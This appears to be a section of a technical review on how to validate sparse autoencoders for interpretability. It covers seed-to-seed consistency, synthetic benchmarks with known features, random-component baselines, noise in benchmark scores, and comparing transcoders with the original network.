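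### Agreement between seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

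Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. An interpretable latent from one training run can therefore be missing from another.

Longer training raised the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents per input lowered it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a universal list of features.

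Comparisons of this kind need different random seeds. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed helped another group match latents between SAEs from adjacent layers of the same model.

### Should consistency be a requirement?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat agreement between runs as an essential criterion for SAEs. They measure it by the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of two dictionaries with $d$ latents each:

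$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac1d\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big|\cos(a_i,a'_{\pi(i)})\big| .$$

TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. This is compatible with the 42% above, because the score is an average similarity and the 42% is the share of latents above a threshold. The score also ignores the encoder, and the SAEs were smaller and came from a different place in the network. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest score over three runs, so the 0.80 shows what tuning can achieve. An SAE tuned for other purposes may well score lower.

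The average also hides a large difference in similarity between the latents that fired most often (0.96) and the rarest (0.51). A researcher looking for a rare behaviour would therefore rely on the dictionary's least reproducible latents.

Song and colleagues support their position with a uniqueness theorem. If no two different codes with $k$ active latents produce the same vector, and the SAE reconstructs a suitable set of examples perfectly, then its dictionary is unique up to order and scale. A set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ well-chosen examples is enough, which for 16,384 latents with 64 active is more than $10^{360}$. Fewer may be enough, but real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly. The theorem therefore shows that uniqueness is possible in principle, and is only weak evidence about a particular trained SAE.

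They also answer several objections. One is that there may be no single list of features to find. They reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable. Another is that requiring stability would stifle exploration. They reply that a single run is fine for exploring, but claims about causes or safety need a measured level of stability.

Another objection is that researchers should care more about whole circuits than about individual latents. Song and colleagues answer that circuits are hard to check when their parts change between training runs. That answer is only partly convincing, because two SAEs could divide the activations differently and still predict the same effect of an intervention. A user who needs only the prediction can compare it directly across seeds.

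Ranking SAEs by consistency alone can also favor one that reconstructs worse. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. They called a latent unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, and stable if it reappeared in at least 95%. About 10% of latents were unstable and 52% were stable. In an SAE with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, at nearly the same sparsity, only 0.3% were unstable, but its explained variance was 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the TopK SAEs.

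The studies also disagree about which SAE design is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones. Song and colleagues found the reverse, and attributed the ReLU design's low score to its many rarely active latents. The studies used different models and metrics, so it is unclear how general either ranking is.

### More training data

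Changing the amount of data is closer to refining a grid. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on three language models. They kept 1%, 5% or 10% of a stream of activations and compared each resulting SAE with a reference SAE trained on all 500 million tokens. They scored the SAEs on reconstruction and other standard tests, and counted shared latents using Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

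On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK limit across a batch of inputs, scored at least 0.984 after 5 million tokens when their reconstructions replaced the real activations. The reference scored 0.989 to 0.991, and a score of 1 means no harm to the language model's predictions. But only 1.1% of latents matched the reference at 5 million tokens, 8.8% at 25 million and 18.2% at 50 million. On Gemma-2-2B, the shares for BatchTopK were 2.2%, 16.9% and 28.9%. Reconstruction scores can therefore level off long before the individual latents stabilize.

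At 5 million tokens on Gemma, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents. This looks like early progress towards the reference dictionary, but the runs may also have started from the same weights. That would inflate agreement, especially if decoders barely move from their random starting directions, as some researchers suspect. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs from their ReLU SAEs, and in two of them both latents have the same index (2782, for example), which would be very unlikely if the runs had started independently.

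It is also unclear whether the study varied only the amount of data. The paper states that the number of optimisation steps was fixed and that each activation was used once. These statements are hard to reconcile, because with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the smaller runs also had fewer steps, part of the mismatch comes from less training. Reusing the 5 million activations a hundred times would separate the effect of less data from the effect of fewer steps.

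Comparing two reference runs with different seeds would also help, because it would show the most agreement we could expect from a smaller run. If the two references shared only 30% of their latents, a 29% match at 50 million tokens would be close to that maximum.

### Errors from the encoder

Even with a perfect dictionary, an SAE can give the wrong latent activations. For a fixed decoder, the best code for an activation vector $h$ is the non-negative $z$ that minimises the training loss on that vector, $J(z;h)$. Finding this $z$ requires a search for each input, but an SAE's encoder computes a code in a single step. The resulting drop in accuracy is called the amortisation gap because the encoder is trained once and then used in place of the search on all later inputs.

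A small example shows why training cannot always close the gap. Three features have unit directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ in a plane, at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, so $w_2=w_1+w_3$. Only one feature is active at a time, with varying strength. A search easily finds that an input along $w_2$ needs only one latent. For a ReLU encoder to output the correct strength of feature 2 at every level, its second latent needs a bias of zero and encoder weights $r$ with $r\cdot w_2=1$. But then $r\cdot w_1+r\cdot w_3=1$, so at least one of these terms is positive, and the latent also fires when the corresponding feature is present alone.

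*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a more general result for two or more active features. When $N$ features share $M<N$ dimensions, the encoder computes all $N$ readings from the same $M$ numbers, so the readings cannot vary independently. The encoder must therefore get some sparse codes wrong even where a search could recover them. The theorem shows that this gap between the encoder and the search is not zero, but it may still be small on the inputs that matter.

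A synthetic test measured encoder error separately by fixing the true dictionary, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. An encoder with an extra hidden layer produced codes that correlated nearly 10% better with the true codes than the SAE encoder's did. A search that started from the SAE's codes did best.

On real activations nobody knows the true codes, but the gap in the loss is still measurable:

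$$G=\mathbb{E}_h\Big[J\big(z_{\text{enc}}(h);h\big)-\min_{z\ge 0}J(z;h)\Big].$$

The tester freezes the decoder, searches for the best code for each activation in a sample, and measures the gap between the loss of that code and the loss of the encoder's code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder returns an optimal code for every activation. With a fixed decoder and an L1 penalty, the search is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima, and standard solvers can bound how far their solution is from the optimum. Solution verification for this part of an SAE can therefore work much as it does in engineering. With TopK, choosing the best $k$ latents is much harder, and an imperfect search may underestimate the gap.

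O'Neill and colleagues also trained SAEs with different encoders on GPT-2. The SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder had a lower reconstruction error than the standard one (0.055 versus 0.061), although it had twice as many dead latents. But each SAE learned its own dictionary, so this comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

### What disagreement between seeds can mean

Two SAE training runs may produce different dictionaries because training is incomplete, because several dictionaries satisfy the specification equally well, or because the activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions. Only incomplete training is a plain verification failure. In the second case, training has met the specification, but the specification does not determine a unique dictionary. In the third, the hypothesis behind the SAE is wrong.

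Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the non-convex loss and its many local minima. This leaves open whether the minima are equally good or some are much worse than others. Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off near 8%. More training therefore removes some of the disagreement, but the rest could still be an optimisation failure if the runs are stuck.

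A second experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that different training runs find about equally good solutions. They pooled latents from several runs, built a new SAE from those that recurred most often, and tuned it briefly. Its dictionary was far more reproducible than an ordinary SAE's, and it reconstructed nearly as well. With further training, some of its latents moved back towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction a little.

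Gerasimov and colleagues also showed how such ambiguity can arise. In a synthetic test, 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. The runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run learned different directions there. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different runs also spanned similar subspaces. But those subspaces had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, rather than just two dimensions, so their overlap is much weaker evidence of the same ambiguity. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

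Training runs can disagree harmlessly when an SAE has more latents than it needs. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 synthetic features. The learned dictionaries matched the true one with a score of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. The true features were present in every run, and the runs differed in how they used the extra latents.

It is harder to show from seeds alone that a hypothesis is wrong. Paulo and Belrose suggest that if a network represents something nonlinearly, each run may approximate it with a different set of directions. The runs could then reach the same loss and still disagree, however long they trained. They would also disagree in this way if several dictionaries were equally good.

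One experiment could distinguish between these explanations. The tester takes a trained SAE and generates artificial activations from its decoder and recorded codes, adding random noise as large as the SAE's reconstruction error. The hypothesis holds by construction for these activations, and the tester knows the correct dictionary. The tester then trains new SAEs on them from several random seeds, and one more that starts from the correct dictionary. Every loss is computed with codes found by search instead of by the encoder, so encoder errors don't affect the comparison.

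| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The run that starts from the correct dictionary ends with a clearly lower loss than the others | Incomplete or stuck training |
| All runs reach the same loss with different dictionaries | Several equally good solutions |
| The random starts recover the correct dictionary, but the same recipe gives different dictionaries on real activations | The real activations depart from the hypothesis |

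If the run that starts from the correct dictionary moves away from it and reaches a lower loss, then the correct dictionary does not minimize the loss, as can happen in the rotated-dictionary example.

Even perfect agreement between training runs would not show that the latents are the network's features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same dictionary if they share an objective, there is enough data, optimisation succeeds, and only one dictionary minimises the loss. None of these conditions requires the network to use the directions in that dictionary.

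*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together. If two such features also keep the same proportion, one latent for their sum incurs a lower sparsity penalty than two separate latents, so every well-trained run would learn the sum. Runs with different seeds would agree completely, even if later layers of the network used the two features for different purposes. To check whether later layers do this, a researcher would have to change each direction separately in the original network and observe the effects.

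## Controlled tests with known features and random components

Repeated training can show that a training method consistently produces the same dictionary, but not that the dictionary is correct. To test whether it is, researchers generate artificial activations from features they chose, so the correct dictionary is known. On real activations, they can instead randomise part of the SAE, or the whole language model, and measure how far the scores fall.

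### Data built backwards from known features

Synthetic tests of SAEs resemble the method of manufactured solutions, in which engineers choose a solution first and then construct a problem that it solves. But realism matters more for SAEs. A manufactured solution can be physically unrealistic and still test the code, because the theory of convergence covers any smooth function.

A sparse autoencoder might recover features that occur independently but fail on features that occur together, so a result on artificial data applies only to similar data. Success shows that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, but a real network may not meet them.

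Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a demanding version of this test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, each in a random direction, with about 20 active in any one vector. Earlier synthetic tests typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions. The SAEs' settings matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. A feature counted as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of some latent.

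The tests compared four designs: TopK, BatchTopK (whose limit of 20 is only an average over a batch), JumpReLU, and Matryoshka, which has nested parts that must each reconstruct the input on its own.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would consider fairly good, but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly. In a second test, the frequencies varied by more than four orders of magnitude, which is closer to what researchers see in practice. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

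The second setting provides stronger evidence against explained variance as a measure of quality, because an SAE that found 43% of the features scored the same as one that found 7%.

The reason TopK did so much better is less clear. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the hard limit on each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But BatchTopK could have found the same solution by using exactly 20 latents on every input. Its looser limit even matched the data better, since the number of active features varied between vectors. Either the correct dictionary had a lower error and BatchTopK's training did not reach it, which would be a failure of optimisation, or the extra freedom allowed a wrong dictionary with an equal or lower error, which would be a failure of the loss. The recovery rates alone are not enough to determine which happened.

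TopK's advantage may not extend to language models. Korznikov and colleagues call it an artefact of the simplified data, because TopK SAEs with random components scored nearly as well as trained ones on real activations. But they also argue that those scores do not measure feature recovery, so the scores are weak evidence for this explanation.

### Why good reconstruction comes cheaply

A rough estimate, which is not from the paper, shows how well random directions can reconstruct a vector. The cosines between one vector in 100 dimensions and 3,200 random directions scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the largest of them is about 0.34. Subtracting the vector's projection onto that best direction leaves $1-0.34^2\approx0.88$ of its squared length. If we repeat this on whatever remains, the share left after 20 picks is about

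$$0.88^{20}\approx 0.08 .$$

A dictionary with no true features could therefore explain about 92% of the variance. This estimate assumes that latents are picked one at a time and that the remainder always behaves like a random vector relative to the dictionary. An ordinary encoder picks all its latents in one step and explains less variance, so the figure is a rough estimate of how much random directions can explain, not a prediction of an SAE's score.

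One SAE design, Matching Pursuit, does pick its latents one at a time. In *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), it had the highest explained variance of five designs but matched the planted features poorly. With the same features in fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose and its feature recovery fell. The estimate above also rises as the number of dimensions falls. With 4,096 random directions and 25 picks, the estimated explained variance is 18% in 1,536 dimensions, 33% in 768 and 70% in 256.

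O'Neill and colleagues found that a search gives better codes than an encoder, but they held the true dictionary fixed in that test. When the dictionary is learned at the same time, a stronger search can make a wrong dictionary look good.

The 100-dimensional test is also hard because active features add noise to the encoder's readings of other features. If the encoder reads each feature along its true direction and every active feature has a strength of 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100}\approx0.45$. By a rough estimate, about 40 of the 3,180 silent features would then have readings above 1, the typical reading of an active feature. Even an SAE with the right dictionary would therefore fire mostly the wrong latents. That may be why finding more features did not improve reconstruction, and it makes the test harder than its matched settings suggest.

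### A larger synthetic benchmark

SynthSAEBench is easier in this respect. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, and the same estimate gives noise of only about 0.21. It is harder in other ways, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to imitate structure they expect in real networks. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent "dog" is. Features with the same parent cannot be active together, and features across the whole set are weakly correlated.

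Each latent was scored by F1 as a detector of its best-matching feature. F1 combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches. Matryoshka SAEs, the best design, reached about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the correct feature labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed.

The SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, because researchers believe that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. An SAE of this size cannot give each feature its own latent, and latents that mix several features can reduce the squared error. Some of the failure to recover features therefore comes from the SAE's size and training objective, and longer training may not fix it.

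Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis that features are directions. This must be true for their data, which they constructed to satisfy that hypothesis. On a real network, the hypothesis could also be at fault. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test, meaning that a design that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work elsewhere. They acknowledge that nobody knows what number of features or strength of correlations would be realistic.

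Training choices can also make a design fail. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench with their own settings, and Matryoshka came last, with an average similarity of 0.31 to the true features at 20 active latents. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include, came first with 0.64. The two teams matched latents to features differently, which may explain part of the reversal, but a ranking that depends on training settings is weak evidence about the designs themselves.

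### SAEs with frozen random parts

The true features in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues used null baselines. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with part of each SAE held at random values. They reasoned that if a score measures what an SAE has learned, a fully trained SAE should clearly beat these baselines.

- The Frozen Decoder has random directions that never change, while its encoder trains normally.
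- The Soft-Frozen Decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- The Frozen Encoder has random encoder weights, and training adjusts only its thresholds and its decoder.

They compared explained variance and three other scores. For automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly, then uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the latent. Random guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new examples.

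RAVEL tests causal editing. The tester copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now says that Paris is in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often other attributes stay the same.

The headline scores were close. The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing. But the best baseline was a different one for different scores, as the averages over three seeds show for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents:

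| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE throughout. Korznikov and colleagues also ran 30 significance tests per score, across two SAE designs and three sets of activations. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for sparse probing and in 20 for causal editing. Each test had only three seeds on each side, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that there is no difference. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines match the trained SAE overall, although the gaps are much smaller than most users of these scores would have expected.

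### How random are the baselines?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is responsible for the most striking comparisons, and it is the least random of the three. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start $u$ can be written as

$$d=0.8\,u+0.6\,v ,$$

where $v$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $u$. Training is free to choose $v$, so each direction can gain a learned component of length 0.6. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. A Soft-Frozen latent can reach about 0.6.

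Korznikov and colleagues argue that the baseline has almost no chance of representing a given feature. They calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that a randomly chosen direction lies within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 latents. This shows that the latents cannot point directly at an arbitrary feature, but they may still carry learned information about it.

Their follow-up suggests that the learned component matters. When they raised the required cosine to 0.95, which limits the component to a length of about 0.31, the causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. With fully frozen directions from the same random distribution, the score was 0.562. Removing the last 0.31 therefore lowered the score more than twice as much as shortening the component from 0.6 to 0.31.

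The Frozen Decoder has a different problem as a baseline, because its encoder learns when each latent should fire. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shows which scores depend on the decoder by shuffling the decoder of a trained SAE so that each latent got another latent's direction. The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and sparse probing with five latents went from 0.858 to 0.857, because both scores depend only on when latents fire. The causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

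A Frozen Decoder's good result on sparse probing is therefore unsurprising, since the score is computed without the decoder's random directions. The result still supports the narrower point that a high score on such a test is not evidence about the latents' directions. The version in the table also used directions sampled from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they reflected the data to some extent.

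The Frozen Encoder is the better baseline for scores based on when latents fire, and the trained SAE has a clearer lead over it. On sparse probing, the trained SAE scored 0.721 and the Frozen Encoder scored 0.638. On interpretability, the trained SAE averaged 0.90, while only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

Chanin went further and randomised both the encoder and the decoder, adjusting only a threshold to keep the usual number of active latents. This SAE did worse than the trained one on all six scores he examined, including interpretability (0.694 compared with 0.790) and causal editing (0.291 compared with 0.697). So the scores can distinguish a trained SAE from a completely random one. But the random SAE reached 0.744 on sparse probing with five latents, which somebody could easily mistake for modest success. Among thousands of random latents, some will correlate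 with almost any concept by chance.

Causal editing can also give a useless baseline a high score. One of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and classified texts no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, where the trained SAE scored 0.527. This is probably because the score averages how well an edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else. An edit that changes nothing fails on the first but succeeds on the second, so it scores about 0.5. Almost any baseline would therefore come close to the trained SAE at that layer.

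### SAEs trained on random networks

A null baseline can also randomise the network being explained instead of the SAE. A network with random weights has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each model.

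One version of the model had every weight replaced with random noise of the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. A second kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input, and randomized the other weights in the same way. A third was the model as saved before training. A control used the trained model but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

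"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" compares sparse autoencoders fitted to trained and randomised versions of Pythia models. It measures interpretability by showing a language model texts with marked tokens and asking whether the marks fit the description of a latent. For Pythia-6.9b, the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the two versions. The gap in interpretability was wider for the smaller models, which agrees with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell trained from random one-layer networks by this score.

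The control helps to explain the result. A random network still gives each token a consistent starting vector, and an SAE can devote a latent to one token or a few. "Fires on the word 'because'" is a simple description that predicts the latent's activity very well. Heap and colleagues tested this idea by computing how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the total that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

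$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t .$$

The entropy of a latent's activation across tokens is zero if the latent fires on a single token, and it grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and did not rise with depth. The latents of the trained and randomised models therefore differed, but the interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

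Other interpretability researchers seem to have accepted the experiment but questioned how much it shows about SAEs. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others replied that the results were valid but partly due to the automated interpretation pipeline. This is compatible with the paper's main claim, which is about the scores. Heap and colleagues themselves suggest that a random network may preserve the sparse structure of its input, in which case an SAE could be describing that structure faithfully.

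The result may also depend on the data. In earlier work on chess, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues attribute this difference to words being both rare and meaningful, which gives even raw text a sparse structure that people can interpret. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the same way.

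These null baselines answer different questions, because each leaves something different to be learned:

| Baseline | What is random | What training still determines | What an equal score would rule out as a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network (Heap and colleagues) | The language model | The whole SAE | That a high score reflects something the network learned |
| Frozen Decoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | The latents' directions | When latents fire | That a high score shows the directions are right |
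| Frozen Encoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | The encoder weights | Directions and thresholds | That a high score shows the latents fire on the right inputs |
| Random SAE (Chanin) | Encoder and decoder | Nothing except one threshold | That a high score shows the SAE learned anything |

### Noise in the benchmark scores

Small gaps between the scores of an SAE and a baseline mean little unless we know how much scores vary when the same test is repeated. Chanin measured this for SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests, which includes the sparse probing and causal editing tests above. He ran each test five times on the same SAE from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, so all the variation came from the test.

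From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores he calculated the smallest difference that a comparison of two single scores can establish with 95% confidence:

$$|\Delta|^*=t_{0.025,\,4}\;s\sqrt2\approx3.93\,s .$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ appears because both scores are noisy. The value of $t$, about 2.78, accounts for estimating $s$ from only five runs.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
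|---|---|---|---|
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability, 1,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
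| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

To apply these figures to Korznikov and colleagues' gaps, we need to match the settings. Their interpretability score came from 200 latents, not 1,000, which makes it noisier. In a separate run with 200 latents, Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.010 for a trained SAE, which would raise the smallest reliable difference to about 0.04. For sparse probing, their headline figure used one latent. For causal editing, Chanin's score averages its two parts, as theirs does. Both studies used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, but with different SAEs.

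| Score | Trained SAE | Best baseline | Gap | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability, 200 latents | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 | About 0.04 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | −0.008 | 0.004 |

The interpretability gap is too small to establish from single scores, although it would have looked reliable against the figure for 1,000 latents. The sparse probing gap with one latent is also within the noise of a single comparison. The headline uses this setting, which is noisier than the one with five latents. With five latents, the gap is more than four times the smallest reliable difference, so a trained SAE seems to have an advantage on sparse probing.

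Korznikov and colleagues averaged the probing and editing scores over three seeds, which should lower the thresholds. By Chanin's formula, the smallest reliable difference between two averages of three is about 2.3 standard deviations (Chanin gives 1.6, but that figure omits the allowance for so few runs). For sparse probing with one latent, 2.3 standard deviations would be 0.02, so the gap of 0.029 would exceed the threshold.

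But these thresholds account only for noise in the test. A comparison of training methods must also account for differences between training runs, which Paulo and Belrose found to be large. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.026 for sparse probing with one latent and 0.049 for causal editing. Given this variation, neither the trained SAE's lead of 0.029 on probing nor the baseline's lead of 0.008 on editing is convincing.

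The figure of 0.049 is about fifty times Chanin's standard deviation for causal editing, and it is not clear why. When Chanin compared SAEs trained from several seeds, causal editing was among the few scores that could still separate the variants, so differences between training seeds, the obvious explanation, may not explain the gap.

### Whether the scores track quality

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin ran two further tests on SAEBench. The first tracked the scores during training to see whether they improved and could distinguish between SAEs. The second compared the scores with the ground truth on SynthSAEBench.

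Two of the scores did so badly that he advises against using them. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained to recognise professions from biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. The tester switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and checks whether the classifiers for other professions lose less accuracy.

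With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training went on. Chanin takes this as a clear sign of a bad measure, since it implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. His argument holds only if more training makes a better SAE, which is likely but not certain, because training could improve reconstruction while making the latents worse. He also left the untrained SAEs out of this analysis. At 10 latents, the completely random SAE scored about zero on both tests, and the trained one scored 0.208 on SCR and 0.046 on TPP. The falling curves therefore show that further training can lower these scores, but not that untrained SAEs score higher than trained ones.

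The comparison with planted features does not depend on that assumption. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench, built artificial versions of the tests, and checked whether SAEs whose directions matched the planted features more closely also scored higher. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the SAEs by score gives the same order as ranking them by how well they match the planted features.

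For sparse probing with 16 latents, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the kind of concept. For TPP at its standard setting of 10 latents, it was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 latents and −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse at the larger setting. Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

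Sparse probing passed this check but distinguishes poorly between good SAEs. On the simplest tasks with 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The version with 113 datasets was the most dependable overall. On real activations, Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between variants that were clearly larger than chance variation, and four of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, the best variant was different for each seed.

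Benchmark scores therefore also need validation. A score is a proxy for a quality that nobody can observe directly in a real network, much as an SAE is a proxy for the network itself. It can be adequate for one use but not another. Some evidence supports using sparse probing to rank clearly different SAEs, but little supports using it to choose between variants of one design or to certify that a latent's direction is a feature.

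Nobody has run a comparable check on automated interpretability or causal editing, because SynthSAEBench has no texts for a language model to describe and no language model to edit. A language model with a known dictionary, such as the one in *Sparse Transformer*, might make such a check possible. Until then, a high score on either test shows that the latents are describable or useful for editing, but that they match the network's own features remains an assumption.

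## Comparing the surrogate with the original network

Benchmark scores and planted features test a surrogate indirectly. A more direct test is to run the surrogate and the original network on the same inputs and compare the two. Researchers do this in four main ways, listed here from least to most demanding.

| What should match | What the tester measures | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
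| Activations | How closely the surrogate reproduces vectors inside the network | Whether the remaining errors matter, and whether the latents are the network's features |
| Outputs after substitution | Whether the network makes the same predictions with the surrogate in place of its own parts | Whether the surrogate reaches those predictions in the same way |
| Responses to interventions | Whether the same change has the same effects in both | Changes nobody tried, and anything the test held fixed |
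| Mechanism | Partial signs of it, such as how each output depends on each input | Steps that these signs do not capture |

### Matching activations

The most detailed comparison for transcoders comes from Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial one. A latent in a CLT reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the latent activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

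$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million latents, with 88 active per token on average and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

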